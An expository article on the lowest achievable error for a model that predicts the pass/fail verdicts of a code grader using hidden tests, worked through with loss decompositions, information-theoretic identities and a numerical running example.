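# The lowest error a model can reach when predicting a grader that sees hidden data

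## A grader, its imitator and what each can see

The Bayes error of a prediction problem is the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach from the input it receives. Statisticians use it to separate mistakes that a better method would avoid from those that no method can avoid. It matters when one system learns to predict the verdicts of another that has more information. For example, even the best model will usually mispredict some of the marks given by an examiner with a private answer key, because those marks depend partly on information the model does not have.

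One example of a grader that sees hidden data is a program that marks the work of a coding agent, a language model that edits the files of a software project. The agent receives a description of a bug, called an issue, and produces a patch, a set of changes meant to fix it. The marking program applies the patch, runs tests that the agent never received, and outputs "pass" if the tests succeed and "fail" if they do not. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict that output without running any code. They had a stronger model reason about patches that the hidden tests had already marked, and kept only the reasoning that reached the same verdict as the tests. The trained model ends its reasoning with a 1 or a 0, and the relative probability of those two symbols gives a score between 0 and 1. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built a similar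 model that reads the whole record of an agent's work on an issue and answers YES or NO.

The **grader** is the marking program, and the **imitator** is the model that predicts its marks. The grader's verdict, Y, is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The visible input, X, is everything the imitator receives about a case. The hidden data, Z, is what the grader uses but the imitator does not receive, which here is the test suite.

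X is part of the set-up and varies between imitators, even for the same kind of grader. The Dockerless model receives the issue, the candidate patch, read access to the project's files and a reference patch, which is a known correct fix. The model in *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) works without a reference patch and compares several candidate patches for the same issue. These models face different prediction problems, so the lowest error they can reach can differ regardless of how good each model is.

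The pass probability, η(x), is the probability that the verdict is pass, given the visible input x. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even if the grader follows a deterministic rule. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, constructed simulated cases of this sort. A deterministic rule turns a full set of factors into an outcome, and a written memo reveals only some of the factors. Two cases can then have identical memos but opposite outcomes, so someone who reads only the memo can at best assign the outcome a probability.

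### Why anyone trains an imitator

The main reason to predict a test result instead of running the test is that running it takes more work. Running a project's tests requires a working copy of its software environment, with the right version of every library, plus scripts that find the relevant tests, start them and read the results. Zeng and colleagues point out that even advanced automated pipelines can do this for only a limited share of projects, and that many private or old codebases have no usable test suite. An imitator trained on other projects can still produce a verdict for such projects.

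Speed is a second reason to use an imitator, though a less clear one. An imitator that reads a patch once and returns a score is fast, but the Dockerless model generates two to four questions about each patch and runs a separate sub-agent to search the project's files for each answer.

The demand for verdicts comes largely from training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training procedure shifts it towards the attempts that earned a higher reward, so every attempt needs a verdict. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* argues that the supply of verdicts, not data, is now the bottleneck for coding agents. Shum and colleagues add that a bare pass or fail cannot rank two failing attempts, whereas an imitator's score can take any value between 0 and 1. However, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes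 that judgements made without running the code can be less reliable, harder to interpret and sometimes sensitive to stylistic patterns unrelated to whether the code works.

An imitator tries to predict the grader's verdict, which may be wrong about the code. Shum and colleagues note that tests from real projects are often overly specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue, so a good patch can fail. An imitator that calls such a patch good has made an error, because "error" here means disagreement with the grader.

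### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) explains one bit as the information that rules out half of the probability. An outcome of probability p therefore carries log₂(1/p) bits. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, and an outcome with a probability of one in four carries 2 bits.

**Entropy**, H(Y), is the average of that quantity over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.152 bits and tails carries 3.322, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.469 bits. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of zero because the outcome is certain.

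A bag holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one without looking and flips it. Heads comes up with probability 3/4, so the entropy of the flip is 0.811 bits. If they inspect the coin before flipping it, 1 bit of uncertainty remains when the coin is fair and none when it is two-headed. The two coins are equally likely, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits. This average is the **conditional entropy** H(Y|X), where Y is the result of the flip and X is the identity of the coin.

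The inspection was worth 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. That difference is the **mutual information** between X and Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It is an average, and uncertainty can rise in single cases. If a person inspects the coin and finds that it is fair, their uncertainty about the result rises from 0.811 bits to 1 bit.

Suppose finally that the person who has inspected the coin also gets a photograph of it after it has landed. Call the photograph Z. It removes the whole of the remaining half bit. The **conditional mutual information** I(Y;Z|X) is the average number of bits by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X:

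I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z)

For the photograph this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits. For a grader it is how much the hidden data reduces uncertainty about the verdict for someone who already has the visible input. The last term, H(Y|X,Z), is the **grader noise**, the uncertainty about the verdict that remains even for someone who has everything the grader used.

### Three ways to score a prediction

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was, and its average over many cases is the expected loss, or risk. Three losses recur in work on imitators.

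- The **0-1 loss** is 1 if the predicted verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average is the share of wrong predictions.
- The **squared error** applies to a predicted probability q of a pass. It is (q − Y)², so a forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the verdict is pass and 0.81 if it is fail.
- The **log loss** is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the forecast gave to the verdict that actually came. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.152 bits after a pass and 3.322 bits after a fail, the same figures as for the biased coin above.

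The losses disagree about what counts as a good forecast. Take a visible input whose pass probability is η = 0.8, and turn a forecast above one half into the guess "pass" and a forecast below it into "fail". The expected losses of four forecasts are:

| Forecast q | Share wrong | Squared error | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.320 | 1.205 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.854 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.722 |
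| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.196 | 1.340 |

Forecasts of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.99 have the same 0-1 loss because they all lead to the same guess. Squared error and log loss reach their minimum only at the true probability, so statisticians call them strictly proper. Log loss penalizes false confidence much more heavily than squared error does. The forecast of 0.99 does slightly better than 0.60 on squared error but far worse on log loss.

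Even the perfect forecast of 0.80 pays 0.722 bits, which is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The forecast of 0.99 pays 0.618 bits more than that. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the forecast from the true probabilities, and Dai and colleagues use it as their main measure of forecast quality because it isolates the part of the log loss that a model could still avoid. (They report it in nats, which use natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.693 nats.)

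When an imitator supplies rewards, its probability matters as well as its guess. Shum and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.9 on attempts that are correct only 60% of the time. "Pass" is still the best guess, but the score is too high to be an accurate training reward.

### The Bayes predictor and the Bayes error

Suppose someone knew η(x) for every x. The best possible guess is then easy to find. At a given x, "pass" is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and "fail" is wrong with probability η(x), so the best guess is "pass" when η(x) is at least one half and "fail" otherwise. This rule is the **Bayes predictor**. The share of wrong predictions is an average over inputs, and the rule attains the smaller of the two probabilities at every single input, so no other rule can do better overall. Its error rate is the **Bayes error**:

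Bayes error = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))]

where E stands for the average over all the inputs that occur. Nowak (2009), in *Lecture 2*, writes the proof out in full and also derives the price of departing from the rule. Wherever another classifier gives the opposite answer, it adds |2η(x) − 1| to the error probability at that input. At η = 0.8 the price is 0.6, the difference between 0.80 and 0.20 in the table. At η = 0.5 the price is zero, because both guesses are equally bad.

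The formula for the Bayes error doesn't involve a classifier. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) uses this to estimate the error without training anything: given the true η for a sample of inputs, one can average min(η, 1 − η). However, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) notes that only an oracle would know those probabilities.

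The **error floor** is the lowest expected loss that any predictor can reach using only X. When the loss is the share of wrong predictions, the floor is the Bayes error. Under squared error or log loss, a predictor reaches the floor by reporting η(x) itself, and under log loss the floor equals the conditional entropy H(Y|X).

### A running example

A small invented case makes these quantities easy to compute. The exercise is to write a function that returns the average of a list of numbers. The edge case is an empty list, where a careless function divides by zero and crashes. Submissions come in three types:

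| Type | Share of submissions | Behaviour | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Handles every list, so it always passes | 1 |
| B | 30% | Correct except on the empty list | 0.6 |
| C | 20% | Wrong on ordinary lists, so it always fails | 0 |

The hidden suite includes an empty-list test with probability 0.4, independently of the submission. A type B submission passes exactly when the suite lacks that test, so its probability of passing is 0.6. The visible input X is the submission's code, and a capable enough reader can tell the type from the code. The hidden data Z is whether the suite contains the empty-list test.

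The Bayes predictor predicts "pass" for types A and B and "fail" for type C. It is wrong only when the grader runs a type B submission against a suite with the empty-list test, so the Bayes error is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%.

That figure depends on drawing a new suite for each submission. If every submission were graded with the same suite, a single verdict on a type B submission would reveal whether that suite included the test, and an imitator that learned from past verdicts could predict every later one correctly.

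### Three reasons for a wrong prediction

When an imitator predicts "pass" and the grader returns "fail", the imitator may have lacked data the grader had. In the example, it correctly identified a type B submission and made the best available guess, but the suite happened to contain the empty-list test. A larger model or a longer training run would lead to the same mistake, but access to the suite would prevent it.

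The error may instead come from the imitator's lack of skill. If it mistook a type C submission for type A, the bug was visible in the code and a better imitator would have found it. Training can remove errors of this kind, which occur either because the family of models contains no good predictor or because the sample of verdicts was too small to find one.

The grader itself may also be random. Some tests are flaky because they depend on timing or a network connection, so they can give different results on two runs of the same code. A human examiner may mark the same script differently on different days. Access to the test suite or the examiner's notes does not help predict this variation, because the verdict varies even when X and Z are fixed. The running example has no grader noise, so all of its 12% comes from missing data.

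One wrong prediction rarely shows which of the three caused it, and the line between missing data and missing skill depends on X. Zeng and colleagues mention that whether a patch works often depends on whether the failing behaviour ever calls the function that the patch changes. For an imitator that receives only the text of the patch, that fact can be missing data. Once the imitator can search the project's files, the same fact is part of X, and a failure to find it is a lack of skill. The line also depends on what X implies. If the exercise text said that the function must handle empty lists, and suites usually tested what the text demanded, a good reader would put the chance of the empty-list test well above 0.4. An imitator that ignored the hint would make an avoidable error, even though it had never received the suite.

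## Proof: how an imitator's error splits into three parts

Over many cases, simple subtraction separates the loss caused by missing data from the loss caused by missing skill. Write L(q) for the expected loss of an imitator q, and L₀ for the error floor. The imitator comes from some class of models, for instance all the functions that one neural network can compute as its weights vary. Let b be the predictor in that class with the lowest expected loss. Then

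L(q) = L₀ + [L(b) − L₀] + [L(q) − L(b)]

The equation holds under any loss because L₀ and L(b) cancel. The first bracket is the **approximation error** and the second is the **estimation error**. The first cannot be negative because no predictor has a loss below L₀, and neither can the second, because b has the lowest loss in the class q belongs to. Statisticians call their sum the excess risk. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) writes the split as a telescoping sum and credits it to Barron in 1994.

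The equation describes one trained imitator. Training on a different sample of verdicts would have produced a different q, so theorists usually average the estimation error over all possible training samples.

Training seldom finds the best fit even to the sample it has. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, therefore add a term. Let f be the predictor in the class that fits the sample best, and let q be the one at which training stopped. The estimation error then splits again:

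L(q) − L(b) = [L(f) − L(b)] + [L(q) − L(f)]

The last bracket is the **optimization error**. Bottou and Bousquet argue that there is little point in reducing it to zero, because the sample only approximates the cases the model will have to predict. When computing time is the limiting factor, a crude training algorithm that processes more examples can beat a precise one. They calculate that, of four algorithms, the two that adjust the model after every example are the worst at fitting the sample but the best at predicting new cases.

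Their optimization error can even be negative, because a model that stops training early sometimes does better on new cases than the perfect fit would. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, measure this error on the training sample instead, where it is never negative, but they get an upper bound rather than an exact equation. The excess risk is at most the approximation error, plus the optimization error, plus twice the largest gap between sample loss and true loss anywhere in the class. The gap counts twice because the proof switches between true loss and sample loss once for q and once for b. In the calculations below, the estimation error includes any optimization error.

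### The split under log loss, squared error and 0-1 loss

Take one visible input x with pass probability η, and let q now stand for the imitator's forecast at x. The verdict is a pass with probability η, which costs log₂(1/q), and a fail with probability 1 − η, which costs log₂(1/(1 − q)). The expected log loss at x is

η log₂(1/q) + (1 − η) log₂(1/(1 − q))

The logarithm of 1/q equals the logarithm of 1/η plus the logarithm of η/q. Rewriting both terms in this way gives two groups:

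- η log₂(1/η) + (1 − η) log₂(1/(1 − η)), which does not contain the forecast. It is the entropy of the verdict at x, written h(η).
- η log₂(η/q) + (1 − η) log₂((1 − η)/(1 − q)), which is the KL divergence of the forecast from the true probabilities, written D(η‖q).

The divergence is zero when q = η and positive otherwise. The proof uses the fact that ln t is never more than t − 1. With t = q/η for a pass and t = (1 − q)/(1 − η) for a fail, it shows that −D (in nats) is at most (q − η) + ((1 − q) − (1 − η)), which is zero. Averaging over all inputs then gives

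expected log loss = H(Y|X) + E[D(η‖q)]

For squared error, the trick is to insert η between the verdict and the forecast: Y − q = (Y − η) + (η − q). Squaring produces (Y − η)², (η − q)² and a cross term, 2(Y − η)(η − q). At a fixed x the verdict averages η, so the cross term averages zero. The first square averages η(1 − η)² + (1 − η)η², which simplifies to η(1 − η). Therefore

expected squared error = E[η(1 − η)] + E[(η − q)²]

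*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) gives this proof and then divides the second term into bias and variance. Squared bias measures how far the average forecast, over all possible training samples, lies from η. Variance measures how much forecasts scatter around that average. Bias resembles approximation error and variance resembles estimation error, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that they differ. For example, a training procedure that pulled every forecast towards one half would change the bias but not the approximation error, which depends only on which predictors the class contains.

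Under 0-1 loss, the excess at an input is zero when the imitator and the Bayes predictor make the same guess, and |2η − 1|, the price that Nowak derives, when they differ. Therefore

share wrong = E[min(η, 1 − η)] + E[|2η − 1|], where the second average counts only inputs on which the imitator departs from the Bayes predictor and sets all others to zero.

The last term in each of these formulas is the whole excess risk. Replacing the imitator in that term with the best predictor in the class gives the approximation error, and the rest of the excess risk is the estimation error.

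The floor equals the conditional entropy H(Y|X) only under log loss. The other two floors measure the same leftover uncertainty on different scales. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, make this precise by defining a generalized entropy for each loss, which is the lowest expected loss that someone who knows the true probabilities can achieve. *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) states the rule behind the first two formulas, which is that the expected loss under a proper loss is the generalized entropy plus a regret. Published figures for squared error depend on which definition is used. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) adds up the squared errors on both outcomes, so its floor for a pass-or-fail verdict is 2η(1 − η), twice the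 value here.

All three floors are zero when the verdict is certain at every input, and they are highest when pass and fail are equally likely at every input. Between these extremes, one floor does not determine another. The grader in the running example has a Bayes error of 12% and a conditional entropy of 0.291 bits. A grader whose pass probability was 0.88 at every input would also have a Bayes error of 12%, but its conditional entropy would be 0.529 bits.

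### The running example in numbers

In the running example, 50% of submissions are type A and always pass, 30% are type B, which crash on an empty list and pass with probability 0.6, and 20% are type C and always fail. Suppose an imitator recognizes type C but comes from a class of models too weak to tell A from B, perhaps because they can check the arithmetic but can't trace what happens on an empty list. Every model in the class then gives A and B the same forecast. Types A and B make up 80% of submissions, and (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6)/0.8 = 85% of them pass, so the best shared forecast is 0.85.

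This imitator has learned 0.90, an error that a small sample easily produces. Suppose training used 50 graded submissions: 25 of type A, 15 of type B and 10 of type C. On average, 9 of the 15 type B submissions would pass. In this sample 11 did, so the imitator saw 36 passes among 40 submissions that looked alike to it.

Its log loss comes apart as follows:

- Only type B verdicts are uncertain, and each carries h(0.6) = 0.971 bits. The floor is 0.3 × 0.971 = 0.291 bits.
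- A forecast of 0.85 has an expected log loss of h(0.85) = 0.610 bits on 80% of cases, or 0.488 bits overall. The approximation error is 0.488 − 0.291 = 0.197 bits.
- A forecast of 0.90 has an expected log loss of 0.85 × 0.152 + 0.15 × 3.322 = 0.627 bits on the same cases, or 0.502 bits overall. The estimation error is 0.502 − 0.488 = 0.014 bits.

The same steps under the other losses give:

| Loss | Floor | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
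|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 0.291 | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.502 |
| Squared error | 0.072 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| Share wrong | 0.120 | 0 | 0 | 0.120 |

### Why accuracy can hide a poor imitator

The imitator is wrong on 12% of cases, which is exactly the Bayes error, but 42% of its log loss is avoidable. Someone who knew the Bayes error and checked only accuracy would conclude that nothing was left to improve, even with a test set of a million submissions.

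The two types pass at different rates, 100% and 60%, but both rates are above one half, so "pass" is the best guess for each. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* describes the same effect in general terms. The pass probability may be hard to estimate near some input because it fluctuates wildly, but if it never drops below one half, the best guess is still easy to find.

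How much this matters depends on the use. If the imitator only accepts or rejects submissions, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, then 0-1 loss is the right measure and no imitator with the same X could do better. Most of the reasons for training an imitator of coding tests are different:

- **Rewards.** A coding agent that learned from this imitator's scores would earn 0.90 for a type B submission and 0.90 for a type A one. It would gain nothing by adding the check for an empty list, although the real grader would raise its average reward from 0.6 to 1.
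- **Choosing between attempts.** Given one submission of each type, the imitator can only toss a coin, and its choice passes 80% of the time. An imitator that reported η would pick type A and pass every time.
- **Unequal costs.** If accepting a bad submission is four times as costly as rejecting a good one, the best policy is to accept only when the pass probability is above 0.8. Type B falls well short of that, but the imitator's 0.90 clears it.

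A calibration check, which compares the forecasts with how often the event happens, would find only the 0.014 bits of estimation error. Of the submissions with a forecast of 0.90, 85% pass. Correcting that would remove the estimation error and make the forecasts perfectly calibrated, but 0.197 bits of avoidable loss would remain. Log loss does reflect the difference between types A and B, but a log loss of 0.502 bits is hard to interpret without an estimate of the floor.

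### What more data, larger models and better features change

More verdicts reduce the estimation error. With a hundred times as many, the imitator's forecast would typically be within about 0.01 of 0.85, and its log loss would fall to roughly 0.488 bits and stay there however many more verdicts were added.

A larger or better class of models reduces the approximation error. Suppose a model can tell A from B and learns from the same 50 submissions, in which type A passed 25 times out of 25 and type B passed 11 out of 15. It forecasts 1 for type A and 0.733 for type B. Its log loss is 0.309 bits, made up of the 0.291 floor, no approximation error and 0.018 of estimation error. The estimation error rises slightly because the forecast for type B rests on 15 verdicts, whereas the shared forecast rested on 40. Bottou and Bousquet describe this as the usual trade-off, in which larger classes of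 functions have smaller approximation errors and higher estimation errors. The trade is clearly worth making here, but it might not be with a much larger class and the same 50 verdicts.

The amount of data needed for a given improvement varies widely. Bottou and Bousquet report that the excess risk usually falls at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so a tenfold reduction takes between 10 and 100 times as many verdicts. Progress can be much slower if the class has to grow with the sample. Jiao and colleagues review results for an unknown function of d inputs, where the expected squared error falls roughly as n to the power −2β/(2β + d) and β measures how smooth the function is. With β = 1 and ten inputs, the power is −1/6, and halving the error takes 64 times as many examples.

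Better features lower the floor only if they give the imitator information that X did not already imply, such as part of the test suite. A program that reads the submitted code and reports whether it contains a branch for empty lists cannot lower the floor, because its report follows from X. The report could still help a weak model tell A from B and so remove approximation error. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, makes the general point that more samples reduce the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge of the pattern, while more features per sample reduce the uncertainty in the outcome itself. It adds that extra features can make the pattern harder to learn and, like the inspection of the coin, can raise the uncertainty about a single case.

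| Change | Floor | Approximation error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verdicts of the same kind | No change | No change | Falls |
| Larger class of models | No change | Falls | Usually rises |
| Features that follow from X | No change | Can fall | Can rise or fall |
| New information in X | Falls, or no change | Depends on the class | Often rises |

### The same split in scaling laws

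Information-theoretic work on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's loss falls as its size and training data grow, uses the log-loss version of the split. In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) begin with an omniscient predictor that uses the true rule linking inputs to label probabilities. Its loss is the conditional entropy of the labels, which is above zero whenever the labels are partly random. They call any loss above that level reducible error, which equals the average KL divergence between the omniscient predictor's probabilities and the learner's.

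The reducible error is at most the sum of an estimation term, which shrinks with more data, and a misspecification term, which shrinks with a larger model. In the paper's worked example, an infinitely wide neural network sets the probability of each yes-or-no label, and a network with n hidden units predicts the label. The bound on the misspecification error falls as 1/n and does not depend on the amount of data. The bound on the estimation error falls roughly as 1/T, where T is the number of examples. If the computing budget fixes the product of model size and data, both should grow with the square root of the budget, up to logarithmic factors. With a budget 100 times as large, the model and the dataset should therefore each be about 10 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested the same proportion in 2022, based on experiments with language models.

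The agreement is encouraging, but the theory is narrow. Jeon and Van Roy minimize an upper bound on the loss, consider networks with a single hidden layer, and assume perfect inference from the data, so their analysis includes no optimization error.

For a learner that makes ideal use of its data and has no misspecification, the split is an exact equation. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* that its average log loss over T successive predictions is a conditional entropy plus I/T, where I is the mutual information between the T observations and the unknown rule. I cannot exceed the information the rule contains. If an imitator started with eight equally likely candidates for a grader's rule, it would have at most 3 bits to learn, so its average excess loss over 300 verdicts would be at most 0.01 bits.

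To estimate a grader's floor from a scaling curve, one has to grow the model as well as the data. If imitators only get more verdicts to train on, their loss can level off above the floor. In the running example, the curve for the weak model class levels off at 0.488 bits, which is two thirds higher than the floor.

### Is the floor "irreducible"?

Many textbooks call the floor the irreducible error. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that "irreducible" suggests something permanent. How well anyone can predict an outcome depends on the information they have, and that information changes. In the social sciences, their main concern, surveys predict the course of people's lives poorly, but newer work with administrative records and even children's autobiographical essays does better. Nautilus reported a 2024 study by Lundberg and colleagues, on why some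 life outcomes are hard to predict, as evidence of a fundamental limit. Yan and Rahal think it shows only that the outcomes are hard to predict from what researchers currently measure. Readers who miss this distinction might give up on policies that rely on better predictions.

One proposal reserves "irreducible" for randomness that no future research could capture. All other error counts as reducible, whether it comes from a poor model, badly measured or missing features, or a badly measured outcome. The last source does not apply to an imitator, because it predicts the grader's verdict itself, whether or not that verdict is correct.

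The reply is that the floor is defined relative to X, so it was never claimed to be permanent. Yan and Rahal themselves read the textbook they cite for the term, by Hastie and colleagues, as using it for errors that nobody can eliminate with current models and current information. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, turns the reply into a theorem that reducibility is a property of an uncertainty together with a way of gathering more data. In his construction, all the training cases come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, and the question concerns another region, where the label equals a hidden bit. No number of training cases reduces the uncertainty about that bit, but a single label from the other region removes it.

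The running example has the same structure if one suite grades every submission and the imitator trains only on types A and C. Even a million verdicts on these types would not reveal whether the suite contains the empty-list test, since each type gets the same verdict with or without it. So the claim that more data reduces estimation error also needs the qualifier that the data cover the cases in question.

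Researchers also disagree about whether error due to the limits of the model class counts as irreducible. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in agents built from language models, describes two schools. One calls an error irreducible if no amount of data would remove it within the chosen class. The other counts only the error that no model could remove, because X lacks the necessary information. For the imitator in the example, the first school would report 0.488 bits of irreducible loss, and the second would report 0.291 bits, which is the error floor.

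Yan and Rahal are right about the word, but their objection barely affects the quantity. It is strongest where nobody knows what information might turn up. A summary from their centre, the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, says that in open and changing systems we can never know whether a prediction could improve unless it is already perfect. A grader with hidden data is a more favourable case, because we know the missing information exists and the grader is using it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates randomness that is irreducible only relative to a chosen model, such as the roll of a die, from randomness that a physical theory treats as fundamental. The hidden suite is like the die, because its contents look random to the imitator but anyone who can open the file can see exactly what they are.

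The objection does imply that a floor needs to be stated with its X. If the imitator in the example received a summary of each submission that omitted how the code treats an empty list, its log loss would still be 0.502 bits. But the floor would be 0.488 bits and the approximation error would be zero, because no reader of the summary could tell A from B. If the imitator received the code and the test suite, the floor would be zero.

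## Proof: how much of the floor the hidden data account for

In the running example the missing test suite causes the whole floor, but many real graders are noisy as well. Under log loss, the floor H(Y|X) is exactly the sum of the two effects:

H(Y|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + H(Y|X,Z)

The first term is the information about the verdict that Z holds and X lacks. The second is the grader noise.

### The chain rule

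By definition, I(Y;Z|X) is the difference between the other two terms, so rearranging the definition proves the equation. A derivation from the chain rule takes a few more lines and gives a second way to compute the hidden data's share. For a given visible input x, the probability of hidden data z together with verdict y factors in two ways:

p(z, y|x) = p(z|x) · p(y|x, z) = p(y|x) · p(z|x, y)

Logarithms turn the products into sums, so averaging log₂(1/p) over all cases gives

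H(Z|X) + H(Y|X,Z) = H(Y|X) + H(Z|X,Y)

Either side is the joint uncertainty about Z and Y for someone who knows X. Solving for the floor gives

H(Y|X) = [H(Z|X) − H(Z|X,Y)] + H(Y|X,Z)

Comparison with the first equation shows that the bracket equals I(Y;Z|X). Given X, the hidden data and the verdict therefore carry the same amount of information about each other.

The running example confirms this. The suite affects the verdict only for type B submissions, which make up 30% of the total and fail if the suite includes the empty-list test (probability 0.4). Someone who has read the code but not the suite has h(0.4) = 0.971 bits of uncertainty about whether the suite includes that test. A verdict on a type B submission removes this uncertainty and a verdict on type A or C leaves it unchanged, so on average 0.7 × 0.971 = 0.680 bits remain. The bracket is therefore 0.971 − 0.680 = 0.291 bits,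 which is the whole floor.

The same holds for any deterministic grader, meaning one whose verdict X and Z fully determine. Its noise term is zero, so H(Y|X) = I(Y;Z|X), and the whole floor is information that Z contains and X does not. The bracket also means that this floor cannot exceed H(Z|X). If 99% of suites included the empty-list test and nothing else varied, the uncertainty about the suite would be 0.081 bits, and the floor could not exceed that for any mix of submissions.

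Now suppose the grader is also flaky. One run in twenty times out and returns "fail" whatever the submission. Type A then passes 95% of the time and type B 57%, and the total uncertainty about the verdict divides as follows:

| Bits | Deterministic grader | Grader with 5% timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict uncertainty before seeing anything, H(Y) | 0.904 | 0.938 |
| Removed by the code, I(Y;X) | 0.613 | 0.499 |
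| Removed by the suite, I(Y;Z\|X) | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| Left over, H(Y\|X,Z) | 0 | 0.195 |

The floor of the flaky grader is 0.244 + 0.195 = 0.439 bits, and the hidden suite accounts for 56% of it. Giving the imitator the suite would cut the Bayes error from 15.4% to 3.4%. The timeouts also make the suite slightly less informative. When a type B submission fails, that no longer proves the suite contained the test, because the run may have timed out.

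### Why the hidden data can look unimportant

Someone with access to the grader's files might try a simpler measure. They could compare the verdicts with the suites directly, ignoring the submissions, and compute the unconditional mutual information I(Y;Z). In the deterministic example, 50% of submissions pass when the suite includes the empty-list test and 80% pass when it does not. The remaining uncertainty is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.722 = 0.833 bits, so

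I(Y;Z) = 0.904 − 0.833 = 0.071 bits

That is less than a quarter of the floor, but the suite accounts for the whole floor. None of it comes from flaky tests or from an imitator that needs more training. The unconditional figure is low because the suite matters for only 30% of submissions, and someone who has not read the code does not know which ones they are.

The chain rule also shows where the missing 0.220 bits went. The information that Z carries about X and Y together is I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X), and counting in the other order makes it I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y). In the example the suite does not depend on the submission, so I(X;Z) is zero and

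I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

The last term, 0.220 bits, is above zero because the code and the suite, though independent, give information about each other once the verdict is known. For example, a failed type B submission shows that the suite contained the test. Whenever X and Z are independent, the unconditional figure is never larger than the hidden data's share.

I(Y;Z) can be zero even when the hidden data account for the entire floor. Let X and Z be two fair and independent coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let the verdict be Y = X XOR Z, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. Whatever Z is, the verdict is 1 half the time, so I(Y;Z) = 0. By the same reasoning, I(Y;X) = 0. Yet X and Z together determine the verdict, so I(Y;Z|X) = 1 bit. The floor is as high as it can be, and every imitator that sees only X is right 50% of the time. A true-or-false question with a random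 answer key works the same way, because knowing only the key or only the student's answer does not help predict whether the student passed.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, analyse a milder relative of this case. The label is the parity of n random bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The predictor sees a copy of the bits in which each has flipped with probability p, so the record of the flips plays the part of Z. The best possible accuracy is

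½(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ)

With p = 0.1, the best possible accuracy is 70.5% for four bits and only 50.6% for twenty, although nine out of ten bits in the copy are correct. A verdict may be almost unpredictable if any one of many small details can reverse it, even if X shows each detail fairly reliably.

Peters and colleagues also trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, on noisy copies of bits with randomly chosen labelling rules. The networks came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually failed to predict the labels of clean inputs. They had often learned a simpler rule that did almost as well as the true one on noisy data. So an imitator can reach the floor without having learned how the grader decides, and it may do poorly if someone later gives it the hidden data.

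### What the visible input implies about the hidden data

Hidden data is often partly predictable. Suppose half of the exercise texts mention empty lists, and the imitator now reads the text as well as the code. Suites include the empty-list test 70% of the time when the text mentions empty lists and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The overall share is still 40%, but Z is now partly predictable from X.

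A type B submission passes with probability 0.3 when the text mentions empty lists and 0.9 when it does not. The average uncertainty about its verdict is (0.881 + 0.469)/2 = 0.675 bits, so the floor falls from 0.291 bits to 0.3 × 0.675 = 0.203 bits, even though the imitator has still not seen any tests. The Bayes error halves, from 12% to 6%, because the best guess for type B is now "fail" when the text mentions empty lists.

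I(Y;Z) stays at 0.071 bits throughout, since the relation between suites and verdicts has not changed. When Z is correlated with X, I(Y;Z) can also overstate how much Z contributes to the floor. If the grader's private file were a copy of something in X, it might predict the verdict perfectly, but I(Y;Z|X) would be zero because the imitator would already have the same information. The size or secrecy of Z is therefore a poor guide to the floor. A suite of 500 hidden tests doesn't raise the floor if a good reader of the task could work out what they check.

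### The value of a clue

The text of the exercise is an example of a clue, some extra piece of data W that joins the visible input. The same identity, with W in the place of Z, gives the new floor:

H(Y|X,W) = H(Y|X) − I(Y;W|X)

Under log loss, a clue lowers the floor by I(Y;W|X) bits. This is the average KL divergence of the old pass probability η(X) from the new one, η(X,W), which is never negative, so a clue can never raise the floor. The same is true under any loss, since a predictor can ignore W.

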